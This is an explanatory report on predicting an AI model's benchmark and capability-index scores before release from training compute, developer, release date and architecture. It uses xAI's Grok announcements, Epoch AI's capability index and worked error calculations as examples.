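# Predicting an AI Model's Capabilities Before Release from Compute, Developer, Date and Architecture

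## What can be known about a model before it is tested

Pre-release capability forecasting means estimating how well an AI model will do on tests before anyone outside the company that built it has run them. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text, and increasingly images and sound, and can then answer questions, write software or operate a computer. A forecaster without access to the model has to rely on *metadata*, the facts about it that are available from outside (how much computation went into training it, who built it, when it will come out, and some details of its design). Forecasters can fit a simple statistical rule to past models and apply it to the next one, or they can ask people who know the field. These forecasts matter because governments and developers have to make some decisions about a model before there are any test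 results.

On 28 July 2026, Elon Musk announced the next two models from his company xAI. Grok 4.6 would appear around 7 August with 1.5 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, which training sets), and Grok 4.7 would follow a few weeks later with 2.1 trillion. Musk promised that Grok 4.7 would be better in every way, apart from running slightly slower. *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away* (Mullick, 2026) noted that xAI had published no independently verified test results for either model. Testing a model for hacking ability takes staff, computers and an agreement with the developer. An official at a cyber-security agency who read the announcement that afternoon would have to book these immediately or go without, and would have to decide knowing only the developer, a rough release date and the parameter count.

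Even these details were uncertain. Ten days earlier, Musk had used the name Grok 4.6 for what was apparently the same model, saying it had 2 trillion parameters and was about to finish its initial training, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026). The same site reported in *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026) that Musk later gave 12 September as the date for Grok 4.7 and then postponed that too, so the name, size and date had all changed within two months.

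### Who knows what, and when

A model is first a planned training run, then in training, then finished but tested only by its developer. Its developer can announce it at any of these stages. The regulator's column below follows European Union law.

| Stage | Developer | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned run | Intended size, data, chips and budget; results of small trial runs | An estimate of training compute, if it is large enough | Executives' remarks; outside estimates of data centres and chip shipments |
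| Training under way | Compute spent so far; tests on unfinished versions | Revised estimates; answers to formal questions | Occasional progress reports |
| Finished, no outside tests | Its own test results, which change as tuning continues | Possibly the model itself | Claims about those results |
| Announced | All of the above | All of the above | Name, approximate date, sometimes a parameter count |

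The European Commission (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* say that a company should estimate a model's total compute before its main training run begins. If the estimate passes a legal threshold, the company has two weeks to report the figure and explain how it was calculated. A company that wants to argue that its model will still fall short of the most advanced ones should supply what it knows about the model's capabilities, including forecast test results. A regulator may therefore hold a capability forecast before training has started, though the forecast comes from the company, which benefits most if it is low. The Commission keeps this material confidential. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate models before release since 2 August 2026, and *Takeaways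 for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates its first formal questions to companies to 24 August.

The public has to estimate a developer's computing power from its data centres. The research group Epoch AI makes such estimates from outside, and in November 2026 it put Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. An estimate like that indicates the most a company could train on its own site, but it is a poor guide to what the company is actually training. Musk's engineers are training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, but 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) describes a SpaceX securities filing which shows that the site also supplies computing power to Anthropic, a direct competitor, under agreements covering about 325,000 Nvidia chips. Attributing the whole site to Grok would therefore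 greatly overestimate the computing power used to train it.

Grok 5 also shows how long the planning stage can last. Musk announced it in November 2025 with 6 trillion parameters, for release in early 2026. In April 2026 he said seven models were in training at Colossus 2, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but did not say which would become Grok 5. It had still not been released in early December. Such delays affect forecasts because many simple rules use the release date as an input, so their predictions change every time the date does.

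The gap between what a developer and the public know about a model is widest once the model is finished. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reported on 9 June that the 1.5-trillion-parameter model behind Grok 4.5 had completed training and would reach the public in mid-June. On 28 June it was still in private testing at SpaceX and Tesla, and further training was still improving it, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). Musk wrote that early evaluations put it close to Anthropic's Claude Opus, and perhaps above it. At that point, only xAI had the scores, and everyone else had to rely on his description of them. This is fairly normal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessments of AI companies still rest on public information and publicly available products.

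### Training compute

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Regulators and forecasters like training compute because it combines the size of the model and the amount of data into one figure.

For language models there is a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

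Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of *tokens*, the word fragments into which software cuts text before a model processes it. The 6 comes from counting, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains. To process one token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Training then requires a backward pass, in which the software works out how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, and this costs about twice as much again. Two plus four is six. One of the European Commission's own examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

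6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

The official with the Grok 4.7 announcement cannot do this calculation, because Musk gave no token count. The announcement also doesn't give the number of active parameters. Many large models are *mixtures of experts*, which use only some of their parameters to process each token, and for these N should include only the active ones. Two invented but plausible sets of assumptions give estimates that differ by a factor of thirty. If all 2.1 trillion parameters are active and xAI used 36 trillion tokens, the largest figure among the Commission's examples, training took about 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a tenth of the parameters are active and xAI used 12 trillion tokens, it took 1.5 × 10²⁵. A parameter count, which is what developers most like to announce, is therefore a poor guide to compute on its own.

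The other method estimates training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieved. Epoch AI puts this fraction at 30–50% for large training runs. A model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which peaks at 989 trillion operations a second, would have used about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP if the chips averaged 50% of peak speed. The Commission accepts either method if the company believes its result is accurate to within 30%. Outsiders' estimates are rarely that accurate, and much of the work of collecting data on past models is dealing with missing compute figures.

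### What training compute leaves out

The formula fits *pre-training* best. In this stage, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers train a model on huge amounts of varied data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular style of responding.

*Post-training* turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answers, so this training can continue for a long time without human graders. It also produces *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. These models need more computation each time someone uses them. Researchers call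 running a trained model *inference*, and the computation it uses *inference compute*.

The same report found that, since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Two models with the same value of 6ND can therefore score very differently, which makes it harder to forecast from pre-training compute. The European definition of training compute partly accounts for this by including post-training and the generation of artificial training data. But it leaves out the compute used to train a "teacher" model whose outputs a company uses to train a smaller "student", so the student can perform better than its compute under that definition would suggest.

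Post-training can also go wrong in ways that metadata does not show. The September delay to Grok 4.7 may have come from a penalty on long answers during reinforcement learning, which seems to have taught the model to give up early on hard tasks and check its work carelessly. The fault did not change the model's parameter count, developer or pre-training data.

### What a benchmark score measures

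A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. GPQA, for instance, consists of graduate-level science questions, and the score is the percentage a model gets right. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from software projects, and the score is the percentage a model fixes. Most forecasts in the research literature are of scores like these.

A model's benchmark score depends on the test set-up as well as on the model. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Claude Sonnet 3.5 on SWE-bench Verified with a deliberately plain set of tools and got about 33%. The best public result they knew of for the same model, with more elaborate software around it, was 62.2%. The prompts, tools and running time that testers use to get the best out of a model are called *elicitation*, and here elicitation made a difference of about 29 percentage points. A forecast of "the SWE-bench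 score" that doesn't specify elicitation could be right under one set-up and wrong under another.

### Three kinds of forecast

Forecasting methods differ most in the information they require.

This report covers *metadata forecasts*, which use only facts available without running the model. They compare the new model with past models from many developers, and anyone can make one as soon as the model is announced or even credibly rumoured.

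Developers can make a better forecast by training several small models with the same recipe before a large run, plotting their scores against compute, and extending the curve upward. Epoch AI gives two cases in which such scaling was predictable: GPT-4's performance on programming tasks and Llama 3's on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The method works because the data and training methods stay fixed while the scale changes. These differ between developers, and Epoch AI warns that scores then follow compute much more loosely. Forecasts from metadata rely on this looser relationship. The official could ask xAI for its curve but could not plot it independently.

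The remaining kind of prediction uses early test results from the new model or its close relatives. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so a model's scores on five of them are a good guide to its score on a sixth. Pimpale and colleagues mention two published methods, Observational Scaling Laws and Sloth. Both require that someone has already tested the new model family on several benchmarks.

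### Measuring how wrong a forecast is

Judging how much the extra information improves predictions requires a measure of error. Suppose a rule has predicted the scores of five past models (all numbers here are invented).

| Model | Predicted | Measured | Residual | Residual squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 44 | +4 | 16 |
| B | 55 | 50 | −5 | 25 |
| C | 62 | 65 | +3 | 9 |
| D | 70 | 58 | −12 | 144 |
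| E | 48 | 50 | +2 | 4 |

The *residual* is the measured score minus the predicted one. The squared residuals add up to 198, and model D accounts for almost three-quarters of that sum. Dividing by five gives 39.6, and the square root of that is the *root mean squared error* (RMSE), 6.3 percentage points. The average miss, ignoring signs, is 5.2 points. The RMSE is higher because squaring gives large misses extra weight, which is probably right for safety purposes because one large miss can matter more than several small ones.

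A *prediction interval* uses past errors to give a range for the next model's result. Say the rule now predicts 65. If its errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, 95% of them fall within 1.96 times the typical error, which suggests a range of 53 to 77. But five models are too few to estimate the typical error reliably, so the standard correction replaces 1.96 with 2.57, which widens the range to 49 to 81. The stated probability can be checked over many forecasts, because about nineteen in twenty results should fall inside their 95% intervals. If only twelve in twenty do, the intervals are too narrow, however accurate the central predictions seem.

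Pimpale and colleagues took 38 language models with results on six benchmarks, fitted curves to the older models and predicted the newer ones, using one type of information at a time. The root-mean-square error was 14.6 percentage points with release date, 10.2 with training compute, and 6.8 with a summary of the model's scores on the other benchmarks. They counted only pre-training compute and ignored inference compute, so the exact figures may not carry over to today's reasoning models.

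Under the same bell-curve assumption, a predicted score of 60% would have a 95% range of roughly 31% to 89% from the date, 40% to 80% from compute, and 47% to 73% from other test results. Symmetrical ranges like these don't work near 0% or 100%, where a different calculation is needed. The official on 28 July had a date that was about to slip and no way to calculate compute, so the widest range is the realistic one. To get the narrowest, the official would have needed xAI to share its scores or someone else to have already tested the model.

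## Choosing which measure of capability to predict

Pimpale and colleagues measured their errors in percentage points on individual benchmarks. A forecaster could instead predict the length of task a model can complete, or a *capability index*, a single number that summarises a model's results on many benchmarks. The forecaster also has to decide which model the forecast describes, since xAI's next model and the best model available in September may score very differently. These choices determine which past models can serve as evidence, so the forecaster has to make them before fitting anything.

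### Single benchmarks

A forecast of one benchmark score is easy to check, and a regulator may care about that benchmark. But most benchmarks are informative only for a short time. According to Epoch AI, the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, which consists of school maths problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, which consists of practice problems for an American maths competition. That left almost no room for improvement on GSM8K, while OTIS Mock AIME was still too hard to measure progress. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 91% on OTIS Mock AIME, so within two and a half years that benchmark had little room left for improvement too.

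Researchers call a benchmark *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. Epoch AI says saturation usually takes one to three years. High scores are also less informative than middling ones. In a toy model described in *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 95% on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths questions, leaves about five times as much uncertainty about overall capability as a score of 50%.

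If every past model scored between 1% and 7% on a benchmark, the data contain almost no information about when scores will start to climb. If past models scored above 90%, a forecast of 95% will probably be accurate but not very informative.

### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined benchmarks of different difficulty into one long scale. Their formula for a model's score on a benchmark is:

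score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, a single number that stays the same on every benchmark. D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. Epoch AI compares C to a chess player's rating and D to the rating of a chess puzzle. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%.

The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. If all the tasks are about equally hard, models go from failing most of them to passing most of them over a small range of C, and α is large. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks has a smaller α. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%.

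The formula can also be turned round:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D)

The left-hand side, the *logit* of the score, rises linearly with capability, even though the score flattens out near its minimum and maximum.

This example compares two models from the paper, GPT-4 (capability 1.60) and GPT-5 (capability 2.65), on an easy and a hard benchmark. The easy benchmark is WinoGrande, a set of common-sense sentence puzzles, which has difficulty 0 and slope 1 in the paper. The hard benchmark is hypothetical, with difficulty 3 and slope 2.

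| Model | Easy: α(C − D) | Easy: score | Hard: α(C − D) | Hard: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 × (1.60 − 0) = 1.60 | 83% | 2 × (1.60 − 3) = −2.80 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 1 × (2.65 − 0) = 2.65 | 93% | 2 × (2.65 − 3) = −0.70 | 33% |

The same gain in capability adds 10 points on WinoGrande, the easy benchmark, and 27 on the hard one. A forecaster who looked only at WinoGrande would think the two models were close in capability.

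Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 that a complete table would contain. The method works despite the gaps because many models were tested on several benchmarks, which links even benchmarks that few models have in common. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the measured ones. The predictions would stay the same if every capability and difficulty rose by the same amount, or if they all doubled and the slopes halved, so the researchers fixed WinoGrande's values to settle on one scale.

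The fit for the capability scale did not use release dates or training compute. This matters for forecasts from metadata because, if capability rises with compute, that is a finding about the models rather than a result of how the scale was built.

The formula fits reasonably well. R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. The mean squared error over the whole data set was 0.0098, an RMSE of about 10 percentage points. So even someone who knew a new model's capability exactly should expect to miss an individual benchmark score by roughly that much. The scale is least reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks. Few models do well on them yet, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are.

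### An earlier approach: principal components

Researchers used to build summary scores with *principal component analysis*. The method takes a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models. This sum is the first principal component, or PC-1. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation and is uncorrelated with the first.

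Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used this method in *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024) and found that a few components explained most of the differences between language models. Within a family of models, these components rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Pimpale and colleagues also used PC-1 as the summary score when they measured the 6.8-point error. But standard principal component analysis needs a table with no missing scores, and a weighted sum ignores the way scores flatten near 0% and 100%. The formula used by Ho and colleagues deals with both problems.

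### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this scale as the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). To get more convenient numbers, it stretches and shifts the scale, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150. In the paper by Ho and colleagues these models are at 1.81 and 2.65, so 0.84 of the old units become 20 points:

ECI ≈ 86.9 + 23.8 × C

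This puts GPT-4 at 125.0, close to the 125.7 that Epoch AI published from a separate fit. Rescaling does not affect the predicted scores, because the slopes shrink by the same factor.

An ECI forecast can be converted back into benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the same difficulty, 145.4, for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A predicted ECI of 150, with a range of 145 to 155, converts to a score of 72% on ARC-AGI, with a range of 48% to 88%, and 59% on WeirdML, with a range of 49% to 68%. The ARC-AGI range extends further below the central prediction than above it because the curve flattens as scores approach their ceiling. Neither range accounts for how far the model's actual scores might fall from the curve, so a real prediction interval would be wider.

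According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the index moved to a Bayesian model on 4 November 2026. The formula stayed the same, but the new method calculates a probability distribution for each capability, difficulty and slope instead of a single best value. Epoch AI now publishes the average of each model's capability distribution with a 90% *credible interval*, the range that contains the true value with 90% probability if the statistical model is right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because they define the scale, and every other model's interval shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

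The new method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. If s is the typical scatter of scores around a prediction of 50%, the scatter around a predicted score μ is 2s√(μ(1 − μ)). A benchmark with a scatter of 10 points at 50% would have a scatter of 6 points at 90%. Forecasters can use these estimates to convert an index value into a range of scores.

The quantity being forecast is itself an estimate, so some of a forecast's apparent error will come from the measurement. One of Epoch AI's tables, for example, gives OpenAI's o1-mini an interval from 133.0 to 138.0. Values can also change between editions of the index, because all the data are refitted each time. OpenAI's o3 scores 147.1 in that table and 144.3 in another, a difference equal to more than two months of progress at the best models' recent rate of 14 points a year. If a forecast will be scored later, it helps to record which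 edition it refers to.

The current index draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. Epoch AI adjusts scores for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions and for known errors in the benchmarks. For instance, it found errors in 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's main set, so a perfect model would have scored far below 100%.

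### Task length

An ECI of 150 is meaningful only relative to other scores. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure that is easier to interpret. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs models on the same tasks. This costs much more than collecting existing scores, and fewer models have a measured time horizon.

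Ho and colleagues tested whether their scale could stand in for it. They took the models with both measures, fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of them, and checked it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, and the line was:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

This gives a time horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3 hours for GPT-5. Because capability is in the exponent, an error of 0.2 in C, or about 5 ECI points, doubles or halves the predicted time horizon. The line is also based on models from 2025 and earlier, so applying it to today's best models means extending it beyond the data.

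Most individual benchmarks predicted task length less accurately than the combined scale, with a median R² of 0.62 across the 18 that had enough data. GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science benchmark, reached 0.75. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so its predictions were worse than always guessing the average, even though it consists of software problems. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. These results are good evidence for the combined scale, but nobody can repeat the test cleanly with the current ECI because Epoch AI has since added METR's time horizons to it.

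The index is usually the better measure to predict from metadata because it covers more models and a wider variety of abilities. The forecaster can then convert the forecast into task length for readers who need a concrete picture, as long as the uncertainty range is converted too.

### What one number misses

All of this assumes that a single number can describe a model, an assumption with considerable support. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But some of this agreement arises simply because models have improved over time. A model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any test, so benchmarks that cover many years of models agree more closely than those that cover only recent ones.

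Models with similar overall capability sometimes score very differently on the same benchmark. In Epoch AI's data, Falcon-40B and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B both have an ECI of about 104, but Falcon scored 25% on GSM8K and the Qwen model 66%. Some differences vary by developer. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can recognise places in images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

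Greg Burnham found the same pattern with principal components in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). The first component was general capability. The second, which he named "Claudiness", combined strength in programming with weakness in vision and mathematics. The developer's name may therefore help predict a model's general level, and it can also suggest which benchmarks the model will do unusually well or badly on.

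*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) tested how much a forecaster would gain from using more than one number to describe a model's capability. It used 96 model configurations (each a model run at a particular reasoning setting) with scores on all twelve of its benchmarks. The first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. The paper then predicted each of the four benchmarks that imitate paid work from the other eleven. A simple average of the other scores gave an R² of 0.77, and three summary numbers raised this to 0.81. This improvement is fragile, since it appeared with linear methods but reversed with methods based on decision trees.

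Zhu also tried predicting the hidden scores from release date and scale alone, and R² fell to 0.46. Forecasts lose far more accuracy from a lack of test results than from compressing those results into one number. For most purposes, then, it makes sense to forecast a single index and adjust for the developer's known strengths when a particular benchmark matters.

The adjustment can be crucial when forecasting a specific danger. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models can get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field. It publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber-security, on the same scale as the general one. The cyber index includes many benchmarks that the general ECI leaves out, and a model needs only two usable scores to qualify for it.

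Developers may also tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Ho and colleagues tested for this by estimating capabilities separately from benchmarks that leading developers publicise and from benchmarks they don't. The publicised benchmarks gave estimates 0.12 units higher, about 3 ECI points, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of openly downloadable models do more of this tuning, which would make the index overstate those models' capabilities. A high ECI also doesn't guarantee that a model can do useful work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

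### Specifying the test set-up

Forecasters also have to specify the elicitation. Epoch AI ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with different limits on how many tokens of reasoning it could produce before answering:

| Reasoning limit | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None produced | 22% | 3% | 136.2 |
| 16,000 tokens | 47% | 4% | 138.3 |
| 32,000 tokens | 53% | 3% | 139.1 |
| 64,000 tokens | 58% | 3% | 139.2 |

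The developer, date, architecture and training compute are the same in every row, so a metadata baseline would make the same prediction for all four. The extra reasoning more than doubled the score on the competition problems but made no real difference on FrontierMath, which was too hard for the model at any setting.

A model's score also depends on its *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools and manages its attempts at a task. Pimpale and colleagues compared two SWE-bench Verified scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 33% with a simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. The scores are 1.2 apart on the logit scale. A gain of that size would correspond to about 6 ECI points on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and about 15 on one with WeirdML's slope, and 15 points is more than a year of progress at the frontier.

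Published results often omit these details. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that only 21% of the full papers it checked on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was switched on. A baseline fitted to results from a mixture of unstated set-ups will treat differences in testing as differences between models.

Epoch AI reduces the problem by taking each model's highest score on each benchmark across reasoning settings. But Ho and colleagues left out the many scaffolds built specifically for SWE-bench Verified, partly because they would overstate a model's general capability. An ECI forecast therefore describes what a model can do with generous reasoning and fairly ordinary scaffolds. An attacker with a purpose-built scaffold might get better performance from the same model.

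### Typical, best available or best attainable

A line fitted through all past models predicts the result of a *typical* model with the given metadata, and actual results will fall both above and below it. The typical result is the natural target for a named model such as Grok 4.7, especially if the line takes the developer into account.

A ministry that wants to know what the strongest AI will be able to do next summer needs a prediction for the *best model at a date*. Ho and colleagues estimate this by fitting a line only to models that set a record when they appeared. That line would usually overestimate a particular company's next model, because most releases don't set a record. The error may be modest for a leading developer, since the ten best models in late 2025 were within about 0.2 units (5 ECI points) of one another. It would be larger for the models that researchers usually study.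 Gringras and Salahshoor found that the median paper tested models 10.45 ECI points below the best one available at the time.

The remaining option is to predict the best result attainable with a given amount of compute, which matters most for laws that apply above a compute threshold. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, used about a fifth of the training compute and performed similarly. A legislator who expected only typical performance from that amount of compute would have underestimated what OpenAI could do with it. Predicting the best attainable result overlooks fewer highly capable models but wrongly flags more of the others, and the best result is harder to estimate than the average.

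The official deciding whether to book hacking tests for Grok 4.7 would ideally forecast its cyber index, assuming it is typical of xAI's models and runs at its highest reasoning setting. If too few past models have a cyber index to fit a line, the official can forecast the general ECI instead and widen the range in case Grok 4.7 is unusually good at hacking.

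## Collecting compute, developer, date and architecture data

After choosing a measure of capability, the forecaster needs a table of past models and their metadata. A common starting point is Epoch AI's public database, which covers over 3,700 machine-learning models from 1950 onwards, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The developer and release date are easy to find for a released model. Training compute and design details are harder to find, and companies keep them secret for many of the most capable models.

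### Where compute figures come from

Some developers publish a model's training compute. When a developer does not, Epoch AI prefers to estimate it by counting operations from the model's parameters and training tokens, because an estimate from hardware usually involves guessing how much of the chips' peak speed the developer achieved. Epoch AI then grades its confidence in each model's figures.

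| Grade | 90% interval | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | The developer reports the details, or only the chips' utilisation is a guess |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | An important detail is ambiguous, such as the number format used in training |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | Hardware and training time are themselves estimates, as for GPT-4 |

The grade reflects the least certain of compute, parameter count and data size, so a model's compute may be better known than its grade suggests.

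When details are scarce, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, based on how much compute similar models needed to score as well. A forecaster has to leave these estimates out of a capability baseline, which would otherwise be using benchmark scores to predict themselves. Epoch AI records the estimation method for each model so that users can filter these estimates out.

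As with Colossus 2, a company's total computing power is a poor guide to the compute used to train any one model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* gives a range of about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents for Google DeepMind. Epoch AI also estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and development compute paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research.

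Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, data sizes or training time for several of their most resource-intensive models.

Filling the gaps with the industry trend can produce large errors. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so the trend suggests about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a frontier model a year later. But Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, often considerably less, including post-training. backslashN (2026) drew attention to the figure in early December in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. For most Claude models, the trend estimate would have been at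 least 25 times too high. Anthropic didn't give a value for any particular model, and a commenter on the post pointed out that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions.

Companies already know the training compute of each of their models, so they could easily close this gap by publishing it. Ritchie (2026) called on them to do so in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*.

### How far an error in compute moves a forecast

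To convert an error in compute into an error in a score, the forecaster needs to know how steeply scores rise with compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated this from 809 models with results on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. With developer and release period held constant, ten times as much compute raised the logit of the score by 0.789. For a threefold error:

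change in logit = 0.789 × log₁₀(3) = 0.789 × 0.477 ≈ 0.376

If the correct prediction is 50%, a threefold overestimate of compute raises it to 59% and a threefold underestimate lowers it to 41%. The same errors have less effect near the top of the scale, where a correct prediction of 90% becomes 93% or 86%.

The slope was lower, at 0.467, for the larger half of the major developers' models. This table shows how a prediction of 50% would change with an error at the limit of each of Epoch AI's three grades.

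| Error in compute | All models (slope 0.789) | Major developers' larger models (slope 0.467) |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 41% to 59% | 44% to 56% |
| Factor of 10 | 31% to 69% | 39% to 61% |
| Factor of 31 | 24% to 76% | 33% to 67% |

The two sets of assumptions about Grok 4.7 gave compute estimates of 1.5 × 10²⁵ and 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Around a score of 50%, the resulting predictions would differ by 17 points with the gentler slope and 28 points with the steeper one. These differences are for a multiple-choice test and models without reasoning training. Mertens and colleagues left reasoning models out because nobody publishes how much compute those models use while answering.

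Random errors in the compute figures for past models flatten the fitted line. In this data set, models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. If the logarithms of compute follow a bell curve with that spread, random errors of "Likely" size in every figure would make the slope about 40% too shallow, and errors of "Confident" size would make it about 9% too shallow.

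A flattened slope is appropriate for a new model whose compute is just as uncertain. In practice, though, forecasters fit the slope mostly to open models with well-documented compute and then apply it to a rough guess about a closed model's compute, so the forecast depends too heavily on the guess. Mertens and colleagues had to take compute for the large proprietary models from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes estimates. They repeated the analysis without those models and reported the same broad conclusions.

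### Scaled FLOP

Developers can use the same amount of compute to train a large model or to train a small model on more data. For any amount of compute, some balance of model size and data gives the lowest *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Developers often choose a much smaller model and more data than this, because small models are cheaper to run. Estimating such a model's capabilities from raw FLOP alone makes it look stronger than it is.

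Pimpale and colleagues correct for this with *scaled FLOP*, the smallest amount of compute that would have reached the same loss. They start from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, as before. L is the loss, and E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too few parameters and too few tokens. Their sum is l = L − E.

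The next step is to find the values of N and D that reach this l with the least compute. At the cheapest combination, adding 1% more parameters reduces the loss by as much as adding 1% more tokens, which means that αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Solving this together with the definition of l gives:

N_opt = [A(α + β)/(βl)]^(1/α)

D_opt = [B(α + β)/(αl)]^(1/β)

scaled FLOP = 6 × N_opt × D_opt

The European Commission's example model, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, used about 7.5 × 10²² raw FLOP. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants (A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), its two extra losses are 0.225 and 0.128, so l is 0.353. Reaching that loss with the least compute would take about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, using a 10.4-billion-parameter model and 0.76 trillion tokens. Scaling thus reduces the model's compute figure by more than a third, enough to lower a predicted score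 of 50% by about 4 points on the steeper slope. It would halve the figure for a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens.

The adjustment requires N and D separately, but an estimate from chips and training time gives only total compute, so forecasters can't apply it to most closed frontier models. Its constants come from models trained by 2022, and later researchers have revised them.

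### Which models have no compute figure

Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but found that the public data could not support the analysis. The resulting audit, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, covers 62 systems and evidence up to 12 August 2026. Costa looked for models with both a training compute estimate and a METR time horizon.

| | Both | METR result only | Compute only |
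|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models (27) | 7 | 19 | 1 |
| Open-weight models (35) | 0 | 0 | 35 |

Compute was missing for 19 of the audit's 27 closed models, including all those released in 2026. All the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had a compute figure but no METR result. That left seven models for studying how task length depends on compute.

This is a selected sample, and Costa says it isn't a census. The sample favours historically important systems and those needed for the planned analysis, so its percentages don't apply to AI models in general.

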